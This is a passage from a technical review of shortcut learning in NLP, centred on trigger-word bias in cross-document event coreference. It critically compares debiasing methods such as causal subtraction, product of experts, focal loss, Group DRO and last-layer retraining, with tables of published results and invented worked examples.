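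Ahmed and colleagues' filter lets through pairs with matching triggers, as well as pairs whose triggers are listed together because they occur in coreferent pairs. The ordinary version builds this list from the training set, while the Oracle version uses the whole dataset, including the development and test sets. If "hacking" and "murder" corefer in a test article, for example, the Oracle list contains that pair.

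Ahmed and colleagues are open about this and present the Oracle result as an upper limit on what their system could do with a perfect list. The test labels make a large difference on ECB+. With the Oracle list, the score for the filter alone rises from 76.4 to 81.9, and its MUC recall rises from 85.1% to 99.1%. The list is particularly helpful for coreferent pairs with different triggers, which a trigger-matching system tends to miss.

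The table gives CoNLL F1 for each base system with and without ACCI, all using the smaller RoBERTa model as the encoder.

| Base system | ECB+ base | ECB+ with ACCI | GVC base | GVC with ACCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held and colleagues | 84.6 | 86.2 | 82.1 | 85.2 |
| Ahmed and colleagues, ordinary filter | 80.3 | 82.7 | 73.7 | 78.3 |
| Ahmed and colleagues, Oracle filter | 85.9 | 88.4 | 75.4 | 79.0 |

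Ahmed and colleagues had already reached 87.4 on ECB+ with the Oracle filter and Longformer, an encoder that can process whole articles. ACCI's 88.4 is one point higher. In their main comparison, however, Yao and colleagues compare the 88.4 with the 81.7 that Ahmed and colleagues reached with the ordinary filter, and much of that gap comes from the test labels.

ACCI's claim to the best result on ECB+ depends on the Oracle filter. Without the filter, its best score is 86.2, slightly below the 86.4 that Yao and colleagues list for two earlier systems. The headline GVC score of 85.2 does not depend on the filter, because it comes from the version built on Held and colleagues' system, but it is 0.6 points below the best score in the comparison.

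ACCI improved on the base system in all six comparisons, by 1.6 to 4.6 points. Its gains over Held and colleagues' system are smaller when measured against that system's published scores: 0.5 points on ECB+ and 1.5 on GVC. Those scores are higher than the ones Yao and colleagues got when they ran the system themselves.

### Where the improvement comes from

Yao and colleagues tested ACCI without each of its two new parts and without both, using the Oracle filter throughout. The table shows these results beside the base system's.

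| CoNLL F1 | ECB+ | GVC |
|---|---|---|
| Base system | 85.9 | 75.4 |
| ACCI without either part | 87.2 | 77.6 |
| ACCI without the argument-only part | 87.7 | 78.3 |
| ACCI without the trigger-only subtraction | 87.9 | 78.6 |
| Full ACCI | 88.4 | 79.0 |

The paper's explanation of these tests is confusing because it describes removing the trigger words or the arguments from the input. Removing both would leave the model with no input, yet it scored 87.2. The results make sense only if the tests switched off the model's trigger and argument branches and kept the text.

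With both branches off, the system keeps more than half of its improvement over the base system (1.3 of the 2.5 points on ECB+ and 2.2 of the 3.6 on GVC), so something else must account for that share. Clustering is a likely cause. Ahmed and colleagues treat any chain of links as one event, while Yao and colleagues merge two groups only if a score for the groups is high enough. Yao and colleagues say they reproduced the baselines, but their scores for Ahmed and colleagues' system match the published ones to every decimal place. If they copied those scores, the improvement could also reflect any other difference between the two training set-ups.

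The trigger-only subtraction adds only 0.5 points on ECB+ and 0.4 on GVC, perhaps because Ahmed and colleagues' filter had already weakened the shortcut. A scorer trained on a random sample of pairs might benefit more from the subtraction.

Precision and recall also complicate the explanation. If the base system's main fault is linking different events that share a trigger, correcting it should raise precision. But with the Oracle filter on ECB+, B-cubed precision fell slightly, from 80.2% to 79.6%, while recall rose from 90.7% to 95.7%. The version built on Held and colleagues' system shows the same pattern on both datasets. Precision rose only for Ahmed and colleagues' system on GVC, from 68.0% to 74.6% with the Oracle filter. More cautious clustering could also have caused that rise.

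Higher recall could still mean that ACCI relies less on triggers, if it found more coreferent pairs with different wording. Yao and colleagues give an example in which one report says an earthquake "struck" Aceh and another says the same earthquake "rocked" it. ACCI linked the two mentions, but the base system did not. However, adding the argument-only score raises the score of every pair, so with a fixed cut-off ACCI might accept more links of all kinds. Separate results for pairs with matching and differing triggers would help distinguish these explanations.

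### Choosing how much to subtract

Yao and colleagues also varied *β*, the weight of the trigger-only score, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 on ECB+. Performance was highest when *β* was between 0.2 and 0.3.

| Weight *β* | CoNLL F1 | B-cubed F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 88.4 | 86.9 |
| 0.5 | 88.1 | 86.7 |
| 1.0 | 84.1 | 85.6 |

They attribute the drop at full weight to too much subtraction, which removes useful information that triggers also carry. But the cut-off could also be responsible. The only cut-off they state for a pair is 0.5, for the main predictor. If ACCI keeps it, a pair with a trigger-only score of 0.8 needs the other two terms to add up to more than 1.3 when the weight is 1, compared with 0.7 when it is 0.25. Many correct links would then miss the cut-off because the larger subtraction had lowered their scores.

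The best scores in this test, 88.4 and 86.9, match ACCI's headline scores on the test set, so Yao and colleagues apparently varied the weight on the test data and may have chosen it there too. Choosing among 21 weights on the test data would make the result look a little better than it would on new articles. Even a small advantage matters here because the subtraction adds only half a point on ECB+.

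### Swapping a trigger and a participant

Edited examples show more directly what the models respond to. In one pair from Yao and colleagues, two reports describe the chip company AMD taking over the server maker SeaMicro, one using "acquire" and the other "buys". The base system gave the pair 0.46, just below the cut-off, and so missed the link. Replacing only "buys" with "acquire" raised the score to 0.77. The two words mean the same thing here, so this is good evidence that the base system relied on the form of the trigger for this pair.

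ACCI gave the original pair of reports a score of 0.65. When the researchers replaced "AMD" with "Intel" in one report, so that the two described different takeovers, the score fell to −0.21, which shows that the score depended on the buyer's name.

The subtraction can't have caused that fall, because replacing AMD with Intel leaves both triggers, and so the trigger-only score, unchanged. The whole drop of 0.86 comes from the full and argument-only scores. Training on masked triggers could have made ACCI more sensitive to names, but the base system might also have reacted strongly to the same change. In their discussion, Yao and colleagues give the base system's scores for the trigger swap and ACCI's for the participant swap. A fair comparison would test both systems on both swaps, using many pairs.

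Yao and colleagues also discuss three pairs from ECB+ that the base system got wrong and ACCI got right. Pairs chosen this way can't show how often ACCI makes a mistake that the base system avoids. In one pair, the triggers are "murder" and "killing", both in articles about Scott Peterson, who killed his pregnant wife. They attribute the base system's wrong link to lexical similarity, but the two words have similar meanings and quite different spellings. The shared name could equally well have misled the system, which would mean it relied too much on an argument.

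### A causal formula the system does not compute

Yao and colleagues justify ACCI with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In their graph, *X* is the pair of mentions, *Y* is the coreference label, and *T* is whether the triggers match. *T* has arrows to both *X* and *Y*, which makes it a confounder, a common cause that can create a misleading association between the two. A standard way to remove a confounder's influence is the back-door adjustment:

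*P*(*Y* | do(*X*)) = Σₜ *P*(*Y* | *X*, *T* = *t*) · *P*(*T* = *t*)

The left side is the probability of *Y* if someone set *X* from outside, as in an experiment. The right side takes the prediction for each possible value of *T* and averages them, weighting each value by how common it is overall. (Yao and colleagues' version also includes the arguments as a condition.)

In the invented set of 1,000 pairs, the triggers match in 22%. Suppose a scorer gives the reports about Denmark and Spain 0.60 as they stand, and would give them 0.20 if only their triggers differed. The adjusted score is then 0.22 × 0.60 + 0.78 × 0.20, or about 0.29. To compute it, a system would have to score the pair with matching triggers and with differing triggers, and know how common each case is.

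ACCI scores the triggers without their context and subtracts a fraction of the result. This is the direct-effect calculation from mediation analysis with an argument-only term added. It may be reasonable, but the back-door formula doesn't justify it.

The graph is also doubtful. The two texts determine whether their triggers match, so fixing *X* also fixes *T*. The formula requires the probability of coreference for the same two texts with a different value of *T*, but changing *T* means editing a trigger, which changes *X*. Researchers often use this adjustment in medical studies, where the confounder, such as a patient's age, is separate from the treatment.

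### Evidence in one model, bias in the other

Mu and Li subtract the argument-only score as a source of bias, while Yao and colleagues add it as evidence. This choice can determine which mistakes a system makes. The table applies both formulas, with weights of 0.25, to invented scores for two pairs of events, neither of which is coreferent. One pair is the defeats of Denmark and Spain. The other is Denmark's defeat and the goal Denmark scored earlier in the same match, which share the teams, the date and the stadium.

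| | Denmark's and Spain's defeats | Denmark's defeat and goal |
|---|---|---|
| Full score | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Trigger-only score | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Argument-only score | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Subtracting both (cut-off 0.25) | 0.34, same event | 0.20, different events |
| Adding arguments, subtracting triggers (cut-off 0.50) | 0.44, different events | 0.65, same event |

The cut-offs again come from picking the label with the larger result. On the full score alone, the system wrongly links the two defeats and correctly separates the defeat from the goal. Yao and colleagues' formula correctly separates the two defeats but wrongly links the defeat to the goal. Mu and Li's formula changes neither decision, because the low argument-only score for the two defeats nearly cancels the high trigger-only score.

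The data don't always determine which formula is right. In the hypothetical dataset where a pair corefers only if both triggers and arguments match, the two parts are symmetrical, so a researcher could call either one the shortcut and the other the evidence, and the scores would fit equally well. People who call trigger matching the shortcut, as Ding and colleagues do, are drawing on knowledge of the task and of how systems fail.

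Mu and Li face a similar difficulty with causality. In "The earthquake generated a tsunami", the word "generated" states the causal link, and a reader would be right to rely on it. But the word is also part of the context, so the model subtracts some of its contribution. Mu and Li acknowledge that context words can be good evidence and that their model will discard some true causal relations. Subtracting the argument-only score still improved F1 on both datasets, perhaps because the main predictor had given context words too much weight.

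*Beyond Spurious Signals*, which applies a related subtraction to models that process images and text, warns that the method works only if its users have identified the spurious part correctly. A mistake could strengthen an existing bias or introduce a new one. For event coreference, one check would be to test a corrected system separately on pairs with the same triggers but different arguments, such as the two defeats, and on pairs with the same arguments but different triggers, such as the defeat and the goal.

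### Harder tests and later systems

Yao and colleagues tested ACCI on ordinary data from ECB+ and GVC, where training and test articles come from the same collection. ECB+ is a weak test of reliance on triggers because its articles tend to describe the same thing in the same words. Zhukova and colleagues compared 12 coreference datasets and found that ECB+ was among the least lexically diverse. A scorer that matches triggers loses few points on such data, so ending that reliance improves its score only slightly.

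ECB+META is a variant of ECB+ that keeps its documents and coreference labels but replaces event mentions with metaphorical paraphrases written by GPT-4. A scorer that depends on matching words should do much worse on ECB+META than on ECB+, while the drop should be smaller for one that uses the participants and dates. Running ACCI and its base system on both versions would test the central claim about trigger words more directly than another ordinary test set.

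*Incorporating Temporal Coherence to Cross-Document Event Coreference Resolution* (Chen, Li and Zhu, 2026) tests its system on ECB+META, ECB+, GVC and a dataset drawn from Wikipedia, and reports better results than several leading systems. The method uses an NLI model to order events, divides them into periods, and looks for coreferent mentions only within a period, without needing to estimate how much the triggers contribute. Two defeats in different rounds of a tournament could then fall in different periods, and the shared word "defeated" would not be enough to link them. This would not help with two matches played at the same time, or with articles that don't indicate when an event happened.

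Research on Mu and Li's task has also begun to check events against each other. *Suggest-Verify-Revise* (2026) reports better results than earlier methods on EventStoryLine and Causal-TimeBank. A large language model first suggests causal links, and later stages test whether the links are consistent across the whole document and remove those that aren't. In the Aceh article, this check could in principle reject the link between the new earthquake and the tsunami because the tsunami came first.

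## Other training objectives that penalise a shortcut

The event models of Mu and Li and of Yao and colleagues use their branches to correct each prediction, so the branches must stay in place after training. Most other methods use the suspected shortcut only during training. They change the loss so that learning the shortcut reduces it less, and then run the main predictor alone. Many use a bias model, which is a bias branch built as a separate classifier. For event coreference, this could be a small classifier whose only input is the two triggers.

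### Product of experts

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, trained classifiers with a method called product of experts, as did Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*. For each training example, the method multiplies the main model's probability for each label by the bias model's probability for the same label. It then rescales the results to add up to 1 and computes the loss from this combined prediction:

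combined(label) ∝ main(label) × bias(label)

loss = −log combined(right label)

With two labels, the gradient of this loss pushes the main model's log-odds towards the right label by

push = 1 − combined(right label)

Suppose the main model gives the right label a probability of 0.5. In ordinary training, the push toward that label would be 0.5. In the product, the main model's 0.5 leaves the bias model's prediction unchanged, so the push depends only on the bias model. It falls to 0.1 if the bias model gives the right label a probability of 0.9, and rises to 0.9 if the bias model gives it 0.1.

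The invented set of 1,000 pairs illustrates how this affects trigger matching. Suppose the bias model has learned the exact proportions, so it gives "same event" a probability of 64% when the triggers match and 8% when they differ. Suppose also that the main model still gives every pair 50%.

| Pairs | Number | Total push, ordinary training | Push per pair, product | Total push, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
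| Triggers match, same event | 140 | 70 | 0.36 | 51 |
| Triggers match, different events | 80 | 40 | 0.64 | 51 |
| Triggers differ, same event | 60 | 30 | 0.92 | 55 |
| Triggers differ, different events | 720 | 360 | 0.08 | 55 |

In ordinary training, pairs with matching triggers push the main model mostly towards "same event" (70 against 40), and the other pairs push it mostly towards "different events" (360 against 30), so it can reduce its loss by matching triggers. With the product, the opposing pushes cancel in both groups, and the main model has to learn something else that separates the pairs, such as their arguments.

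A side effect of training with the product is that the usual cut-off of 0.5 can be too low for the main model. Clark and colleagues justify the product by assuming that, once the label is known, the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent. The derivation also requires dividing by each label's frequency, a step they skip partly because the labels in MNLI are equally common. In the invented set, only 20% of pairs corefer. The bias model's scores already reflect this rate, so the main model's scores don't. Under the independence assumption, a main score of 0.5 means that the arguments leave the chance of coreference at 20%, and a score of 0.8 means that they raise it to 50%. Clustering at 0.5 would therefore create too many links.

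The independence assumption can also fail. In the hypothetical dataset where a pair corefers only if both triggers and arguments match, a trigger-only bias model is always right about pairs with different triggers. The training signal from those pairs shrinks to zero, so the main model learns only from pairs with matching triggers, where the label depends on the arguments. Without the bias model, it might link Denmark's defeat to the goal Denmark scored in the same match.

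The loss on the combined prediction updates every parameter of the main model, but the bias model's own loss should not update any of them. Clark and colleagues train the bias model first and then freeze it. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train both models together and keep the bias model's loss from updating any shared encoder, as Mu and Li later did in their event model. Both teams discard the bias model at test time. Both also have to know the shortcut in advance, because they choose what the bias model can read, such as only the hypothesis or a few measures of word overlap.

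### Learned mixing and reweighting

Clark and colleagues also tried letting the model decide, for each example, how much to trust the bias model:

combined(label) ∝ main(label) × bias(label)^*g*

The model computes *g* from the example. When *g* is 1, the result is the ordinary product, and when *g* is 0, the bias model has no influence.

They tested this on MNLI examples with two added tokens. A token at the start of the hypothesis usually indicated the label, and another at the end showed whether the first was reliable. The bias model used only the first token. When that token was unreliable, the label it indicated was still right a third of the time, but the main model trained with the ordinary product gave that label an average probability of only 22.5%. The main model had learned to cancel out the bias model's mistakes and kept doing so after the bias model was removed. With learned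 mixing, the average probability was 34.5%. Accuracy on test data with a randomised first token was 63.2% after ordinary training, 71.9% with the product and 75.8% with learned mixing.

However, a model can set *g* close to zero, which removes most of the bias model's influence, and learn the shortcut itself. This happened on a reading-comprehension test with misleading sentences added to the passages. The average *g* was 0.13, and the score (42.3 F1) was no better than after ordinary training (42.5). Clark and colleagues then added a penalty that forces the bias model to have some influence. The average *g* rose to 5.16 and the score to 51.8, but the score on unaltered passages fell from 80.6 to 75.9.

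Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' other method, debiased focal loss, leaves the main model's prediction alone and gives each example a weight:

loss = −(1 − bias(right label))^*γ* × log main(right label)

With their usual *γ* of 2, an example gets a weight of 0.01 if the bias model gives the right label a probability of 0.9, and 0.81 if that probability is 0.1. If the main model gives the right label 0.5, the push is 0.005 in the first case and about 0.4 in the second. The weight can only shrink a push, while the product can also enlarge one.

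Setting *γ* to 1 gives a simpler reweighting that Clark and colleagues used as a baseline. It did poorly when the added token ruled out one of the three labels instead of indicating the right one. The bias model then assigned the right label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so the examples were weighted nearly equally. Reweighting reached 70.4% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for the product and 68.1% for ordinary training.

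Developers do not always have to name the shortcut. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) describes bias models that receive the full input but are too weak to learn much beyond shortcuts. One is a very small BERT, and another is a full-size BERT trained on a small part of the data. *BLIND* (2022) adapts the focal loss to social bias, using an auxiliary model trained on a separate task that indicates bias. One version needs no demographic labels. The risk is that a weak model also picks up legitimate evidence that is easy to learn.

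### Lowering confidence instead of discounting examples

An example that the shortcut solves may still contain useful information, and discounting it wastes that information. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, propose confidence regularisation, which keeps every example but teaches the main model to be less certain about some of them. They first train a teacher, a model of the same design as the main model, in the ordinary way. They then soften the teacher's predictions and train the main model to reproduce them:

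target(label) ∝ teacher(label)^(1 − *β*)

loss = −Σ target(label) × log main(label)

Here *β* is the probability that a bias model gives the right label. Suppose the right label is "same event" and the teacher gives it 0.95. If the trigger-only bias model gives that label 0.1, the target is 0.93. If the bias model gives it 0.9, the target falls to 0.57. The main model still learns that the pair corefers, but not that a matching trigger makes this nearly certain.

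The loss trains the whole main model, while the teacher and the bias model stay fixed and are not used at test time. As with the product, the shortcut has to be known in advance, but there is no strength setting to choose.

Part of the benefit comes from training on a teacher's predictions, even when they aren't softened to penalise the shortcut. Utama and colleagues' BERT scored 61.1% on HANS after ordinary training, 64.4% after training on the unsoftened predictions, and 69.1% with the full method. Training on the unsoftened predictions therefore gave about 40% of the gain.

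### Removing the cue from the representation

Adversarial removal tries to make the shortcut unavailable inside the model. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, used an older NLI network with separate encoders for the premise and the hypothesis. They added a classifier that predicts the label from the hypothesis vector alone. This classifier trains normally, but its gradient changes sign before it reaches the hypothesis encoder. In effect, the encoder trains on

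loss = *L*(full) − *λ* · *L*(hypothesis only)

so it adjusts to make the added classifier fail. The reversed gradient doesn't reach the premise encoder or the final NLI classifier. At test time the added classifier is no longer needed. Developers must know which part of the input carries the shortcut, but not which words.

Accuracy on SNLI fell slightly, from 84.2% to 83.6%. Accuracy on the hard examples, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, also fell, from 68.0% to 66.3%. A variant trained on randomly swapped premises did much worse, with 78.3% on SNLI and 55.6% on the hard examples.

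Belinkov and colleagues then froze the hypothesis encoder and trained a new hypothesis-only classifier on its vectors. This classifier did almost as well as one using an encoder trained without an adversary, so the encoder had learned to defeat the classifier it was trained against while keeping most of the information. Even with a randomly weighted encoder, a classifier reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with the majority baseline of 34.3%. Much of this accuracy probably came from the pretrained word vectors, which training did not change.

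For a pairwise scorer, the adversary would need access to both triggers, because the shortcut lies in comparing them. Removing all the trigger information would also be undesirable, since the triggers are real evidence about which events the texts describe. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raise the same objection for NLI, where a hypothesis-only classifier may use some features that the full task needs.

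### Training for the worst group

A classifier that only matches triggers gets 86% of the invented pairs right, but its accuracy is 100% in two cells of the four-cell table and 0% in the other two. Group methods treat each cell as a group and try to raise the lowest group accuracy.

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) does this directly. Instead of the average loss over all examples, it minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

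loss = max over groups *k* of the mean loss in *k*

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided MNLI into six groups by label and by whether a negation word was present. The smallest group, entailment with a negation, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. At first Group DRO hardly helped, with a worst-group accuracy of 66.4% against 65.7% for ordinary training. A large network can fit nearly every training example, so no group has a high loss left for Group DRO to reduce. With early stopping, Group DRO reached 77.7% and ordinary training 66.0%.

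Group DRO changes the whole model and adds no component to discard, but it needs a group label for every training example. *Just Train Twice* (2021) avoids this requirement by training an ordinary model first, then training a second model with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. In the invented set, a first model that matched triggers would misclassify exactly the 140 pairs that contradict the shortcut. But a first model's predictions also tend to differ from incorrect labels, so mislabelled examples would get extra weight too. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) addresses shortcuts and label errors together. Its baselines include a method that corrects labels using similar examples before retraining the last layer.

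Last-layer retraining changes only the final layer of a trained network. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network normally, then replace its final layer with one fitted on a small set in which all groups are equally common. They argue that the network has usually learned the right features but gives them too little weight. In one experiment, every training photograph of a waterbird had a water background and every photograph of a landbird had a land background. Accuracy in the worst group was 38% on mixed backgrounds but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

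The table gives accuracies from Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison. CivilComments is a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, with groups based on which religions, genders or other identities a comment mentions.

| Method | Group labels used | MNLI mean | MNLI worst group | CivilComments mean | CivilComments worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 82.8 | 65.9 | 92.1 | 55.6 |
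| Just Train Twice | Validation data | 78.6 | 72.6 | 91.1 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation data | 81.4 | 77.7 | 88.9 | 69.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation data, also used for retraining | 82.1 | 74.7 | 87.2 | 70.1 |

Last-layer retraining is appealing for a pairwise scorer because a new final classifier could give less weight to the product *a* ⊙ *b*. It would help only if *s*, *a* and *b* already encode the difference between Denmark and Spain. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, warn that networks sometimes lose useful features before the last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by retraining on features from all layers.

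### What the gains cost on ordinary data

Three of these studies trained BERT on MNLI and tested it on HANS, where the word-overlap rule scores 50%. Their results are early, but they can be compared fairly directly.

| Method | MNLI (ordinary) | HANS (shifted) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, all three studies | 84.2 to 84.5 | 61.1 to 62.4 |
| Reweighting (Clark and colleagues) | 83.5 | 69.2 |
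| Product of experts (Clark and colleagues) | 83.0 | 67.9 |
| Product of experts (Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues) | 84.2 | 66.3 |
| Learned mixing (Clark and colleagues) | 84.3 | 64.0 |
| Learned mixing with penalty (Clark and colleagues) | 84.0 | 66.2 |
| Debiased focal loss (Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues) | 84.0 | 69.3 |
| Debiased focal loss, *γ* tuned on HANS | 82.8 | 72.0 |
| Confidence regularisation (Utama and colleagues) | 84.3 | 69.1 |

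Most methods gained four to eight points on HANS and lost about one point or less on MNLI. None came close to the nearly perfect score that McCoy and colleagues got by adding HANS-like examples to the training data.

Accuracy on the ordinary test set can fall much further. With the older NLI network, the focal loss raised accuracy on SNLI's hard examples from 68.9% to 73.1% but lowered it on the whole test set from 84.2% to 73.5%. Results for the same method can also differ between studies. On FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against evidence, product of experts raised ordinary accuracy from 86.0% to 86.5% in Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' version but lowered it from 85.8% to 83.3% in Utama and colleagues' version. On a test where the claim alone gives no clue to the label, accuracy rose by 9.8 points in the first study and 3.8 points in the second.

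Utama and colleagues traced most of the drop in MNLI accuracy under product of experts to examples that the bias model could already solve, on which the main model had received little training. Putting the bias model back at test time restored accuracy on MNLI but lowered the HANS score again.

Paraphrase identification is the most relevant test for event coreference because both tasks involve deciding whether two texts match. Utama and colleagues trained BERT on pairs of questions from Quora and tested it on PAWS, a set of question pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning.

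| Accuracy | Quora, duplicates | Quora, non-duplicates | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.4 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 9.8 |
| Product of experts | 80.8 | 93.5 | 71.0 | 49.9 |
| Confidence regularisation | 85.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 19.8 |

The product gained 40 points on the PAWS non-duplicates and lost 26 on the duplicates. The average of the two rose only from 53% to 60%, so much of the change came from answering "not a duplicate" more often. Confidence regularisation had smaller gains and losses, with an average of 55%. Word overlap alone was enough to classify almost 80% of the Quora training pairs, so a model had few pairs from which to learn anything better. A scorer trained on the invented pairs could have the same problem.

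Training a model to avoid one shortcut does not protect it against others. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained a classifier by multiplying its predictions with those of a hypothesis-only bias model. This raised accuracy on hard MNLI examples from 77.6% to 79.2%, but accuracy on HANS was 60.4%, slightly below ordinary training. With a second bias model for word overlap, accuracy was 78.6% on the hard MNLI examples and 68.0% on HANS.

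### Classifying posts about unseen disasters

Seeberger, Freisinger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing to Unseen Disaster Events*, compared several of these methods for training a classifier to sort Twitter posts about disasters by type of information, such as damage to infrastructure or requests for help. Place names, hashtags and casualty figures that predict the type in one disaster can mislead the classifier in the next, so the test posts came from later disasters that were not in the training data. The table gives macro-F1 on three collections of posts, averaged over five runs.

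| Method | HumAID | CrisisLex | TREC-IS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 68.6 | 51.8 | 50.4 |
| Product of experts | 26.0 | 20.5 | 22.2 |
| Counterfactual subtraction (CORSAIR) | 68.5 | 51.5 | 53.0 |
| Masking names, hashtags and numbers in training | 69.1 | 54.4 | 52.7 |
| Adversarial removal (EANN) | 69.4 | 52.0 | 51.1 |
| Seeberger and colleagues' method | 70.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |

The product of experts failed, with a drop of 28 to 43 points. Seeberger and colleagues suggest that their bias model captured more than bias, which kept the main model from learning essential features. The bias model may also have overfitted. A hashtag and a casualty figure together may almost identify a post, so the bias model could memorise the training labels. If it gave every correct label a probability of 0.99, a main model at 0.5 would get a gradient of only 0.01 from each post. Clark and colleagues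 warn against letting the bias model overfit for a similar reason. The drop is so far from the earlier results that it probably reflects a problem with this bias model more than with the product in general.

Among the existing methods, simple masking had the best average over the three collections. During training, it replaces each name, hashtag or number with a mask token 80% of the time, and it needs no bias model. Subtraction helped on one collection and made almost no difference on the other two. Adversarial removal gained less than a point on each.

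Seeberger and colleagues' method combines the predictions of a main model and a bias model during training, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, then discards the bias model. It also masks half of the suspect words and learns separate attention weights for each type of disaster. Training without the bias model lowered the score by 0.4 to 1.7 points, so the other parts contributed much of the gain. The method also needs the disaster type as input at test time. Emergency services could realistically supply this information, but ordinary BERT does not use it.

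The table covers only unseen disasters, so it does not show how much performance each method loses on the disasters used in training. There is probably some loss, because a simple classifier trained on ordinary BERT's vectors did best at sorting posts about those disasters.

The SNLI experiment in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) adds little. The paper reports that accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%, while agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. Despite the title, the method is a form of reweighting that gives an example less weight whenever the bias model is confident, even if that model is wrong. It therefore discounts the examples that contradict the shortcut, which a real product of experts would emphasise most. The curves showing the effect of different strengths are simulated, and the paper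 gives two different accuracies for the hypothesis-only model, 57.7% and 45.8%.

### Shortcuts that remain inside the model

A model that predicts better on shifted data may still encode the shortcut. Mendelson and Belinkov tested for this with probes, small classifiers trained on a finished model's internal vectors. One probe predicted whether every word of the hypothesis also occurred in the premise. They used compression to measure how easy this information was to extract. Compression is the number of bits needed to transmit the answers without the model's vectors, divided by the number needed with them, so a higher value means easier extraction.

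Compression was 3.2 for BERT trained normally on MNLI and between 3.6 and 4.9 for all eight debiased models. The models that did best on HANS tended to have the highest compression. One trained with the focal loss had a compression of 4.8 and got 75% of the non-entailed word-overlap pairs right, compared with 39% for ordinary BERT. Increasing *γ* from 1 to 4 also made the shortcut easier to extract.

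Mendelson and Belinkov measured the correlation between robustness and compression for seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, with six to eight models in each. The correlation was positive in six combinations, from 0.29 to 0.76, and negative in one. On SNLI, two debiased models had lower compression than ordinary BERT but still did better on HANS.

They also point out that easier extraction is not necessarily bad. A model might need to detect word overlap to avoid relying on it too much, just as a scorer has to detect that two triggers match before it can check whether the arguments agree. A probe shows that information is available but doesn't show whether the model's predictions depend on it. Kirichenko and colleagues also hold that the features can stay if the final layer weights them properly.

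The remaining information about the shortcut could matter if someone later retrains the model on new data, because the model could easily pick the shortcut up again. *BiasFlow* (2026) raises a similar concern about group methods, that high worst-group accuracy does not guarantee that the underlying network has stopped responding to the shortcut. It may be possible to improve accuracy and also reduce the remaining information. In *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022), a method called DCT made several shortcuts harder to extract than in ordinary BERT, while the other debiasing methods made them easier to extract.

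### Choosing settings without shifted data

Most of these methods have a strength setting, and as with the weight of a subtracted score, ordinary validation data are a poor guide to choosing it. Clark and colleagues had no suitable validation data, so they chose the weight of their penalty on the test sets, which they acknowledge as an important caveat. The chosen weights ranged from 0.005 to 2, so a value that suits one dataset may be useless on another. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues kept *γ* at 2 for their main results. Choosing the best of five values on HANS itself added 2.7 points.

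Results also vary by chance between training runs. When Mendelson and Belinkov trained ordinary BERT five times, its accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs averaged 39%, with a standard deviation of 19 points. Comparing methods on one run each could easily rank them in the wrong order.

Confidence regularisation has no strength setting, so developers don't have to choose one. Seeberger and colleagues chose their strength setting using disasters that were in neither the training nor the test data. Developers of an event coreference system could similarly hold out whole news topics, although trigger matching may work just as well on those topics unless they include enough pairs that it gets wrong.

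Kirichenko and colleagues note that nearly all methods in this literature, even those that train without group labels, rely on group-labelled validation data to choose their settings. They argue that anyone who has such data should also train on it. *UNMASK* could supply some of the labels, since it describes the groups it finds as readable rules. But if the collection contains hardly any pairs that contradict the shortcut, no labelling method can help, and someone has to write more of those pairs.

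## Edited texts as tests and as training data

Editing existing pairs is the quickest way to get pairs that contradict a shortcut. Researchers use the edited pairs to test finished classifiers and add them to the training data for new ones.

### How a minimal edit tests reliance

A minimal edit changes as few words as possible, so any change in the model's score must come from those words. Suppose two reports say that a team defeated Denmark in the same match. The table shows three edits to the second report and how each would affect the output of two crude scorers, one that compares only triggers and one that compares only participants.

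| Second report | Right answer | Trigger matching | Participant matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeated Denmark (unedited) | Same event | Same event | Same event |
| Beat Denmark | Same event | Different events | Same event |
| Defeated Spain | Different events | Same event | Different events |
| Congratulated Denmark | Different events | Different events | Same event |

The score should hardly change when "beat" replaces "defeated", because the event is the same, but it should fall when Spain replaces Denmark, because an argument has changed. Trigger matching gets both edits wrong, since the trigger changes only in the first. Only the edit to "congratulated" detects a scorer that ignores triggers, which would get everything else in the table right.

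Each text in an edited pair is ordinary text with a right answer, unlike a passage with words blanked out, so a researcher can tell a sensible change in the score from a mistake. But an edit compares only two particular wordings, so swapping "defeated" for "beat" doesn't measure how much the trigger contributes to the score overall.

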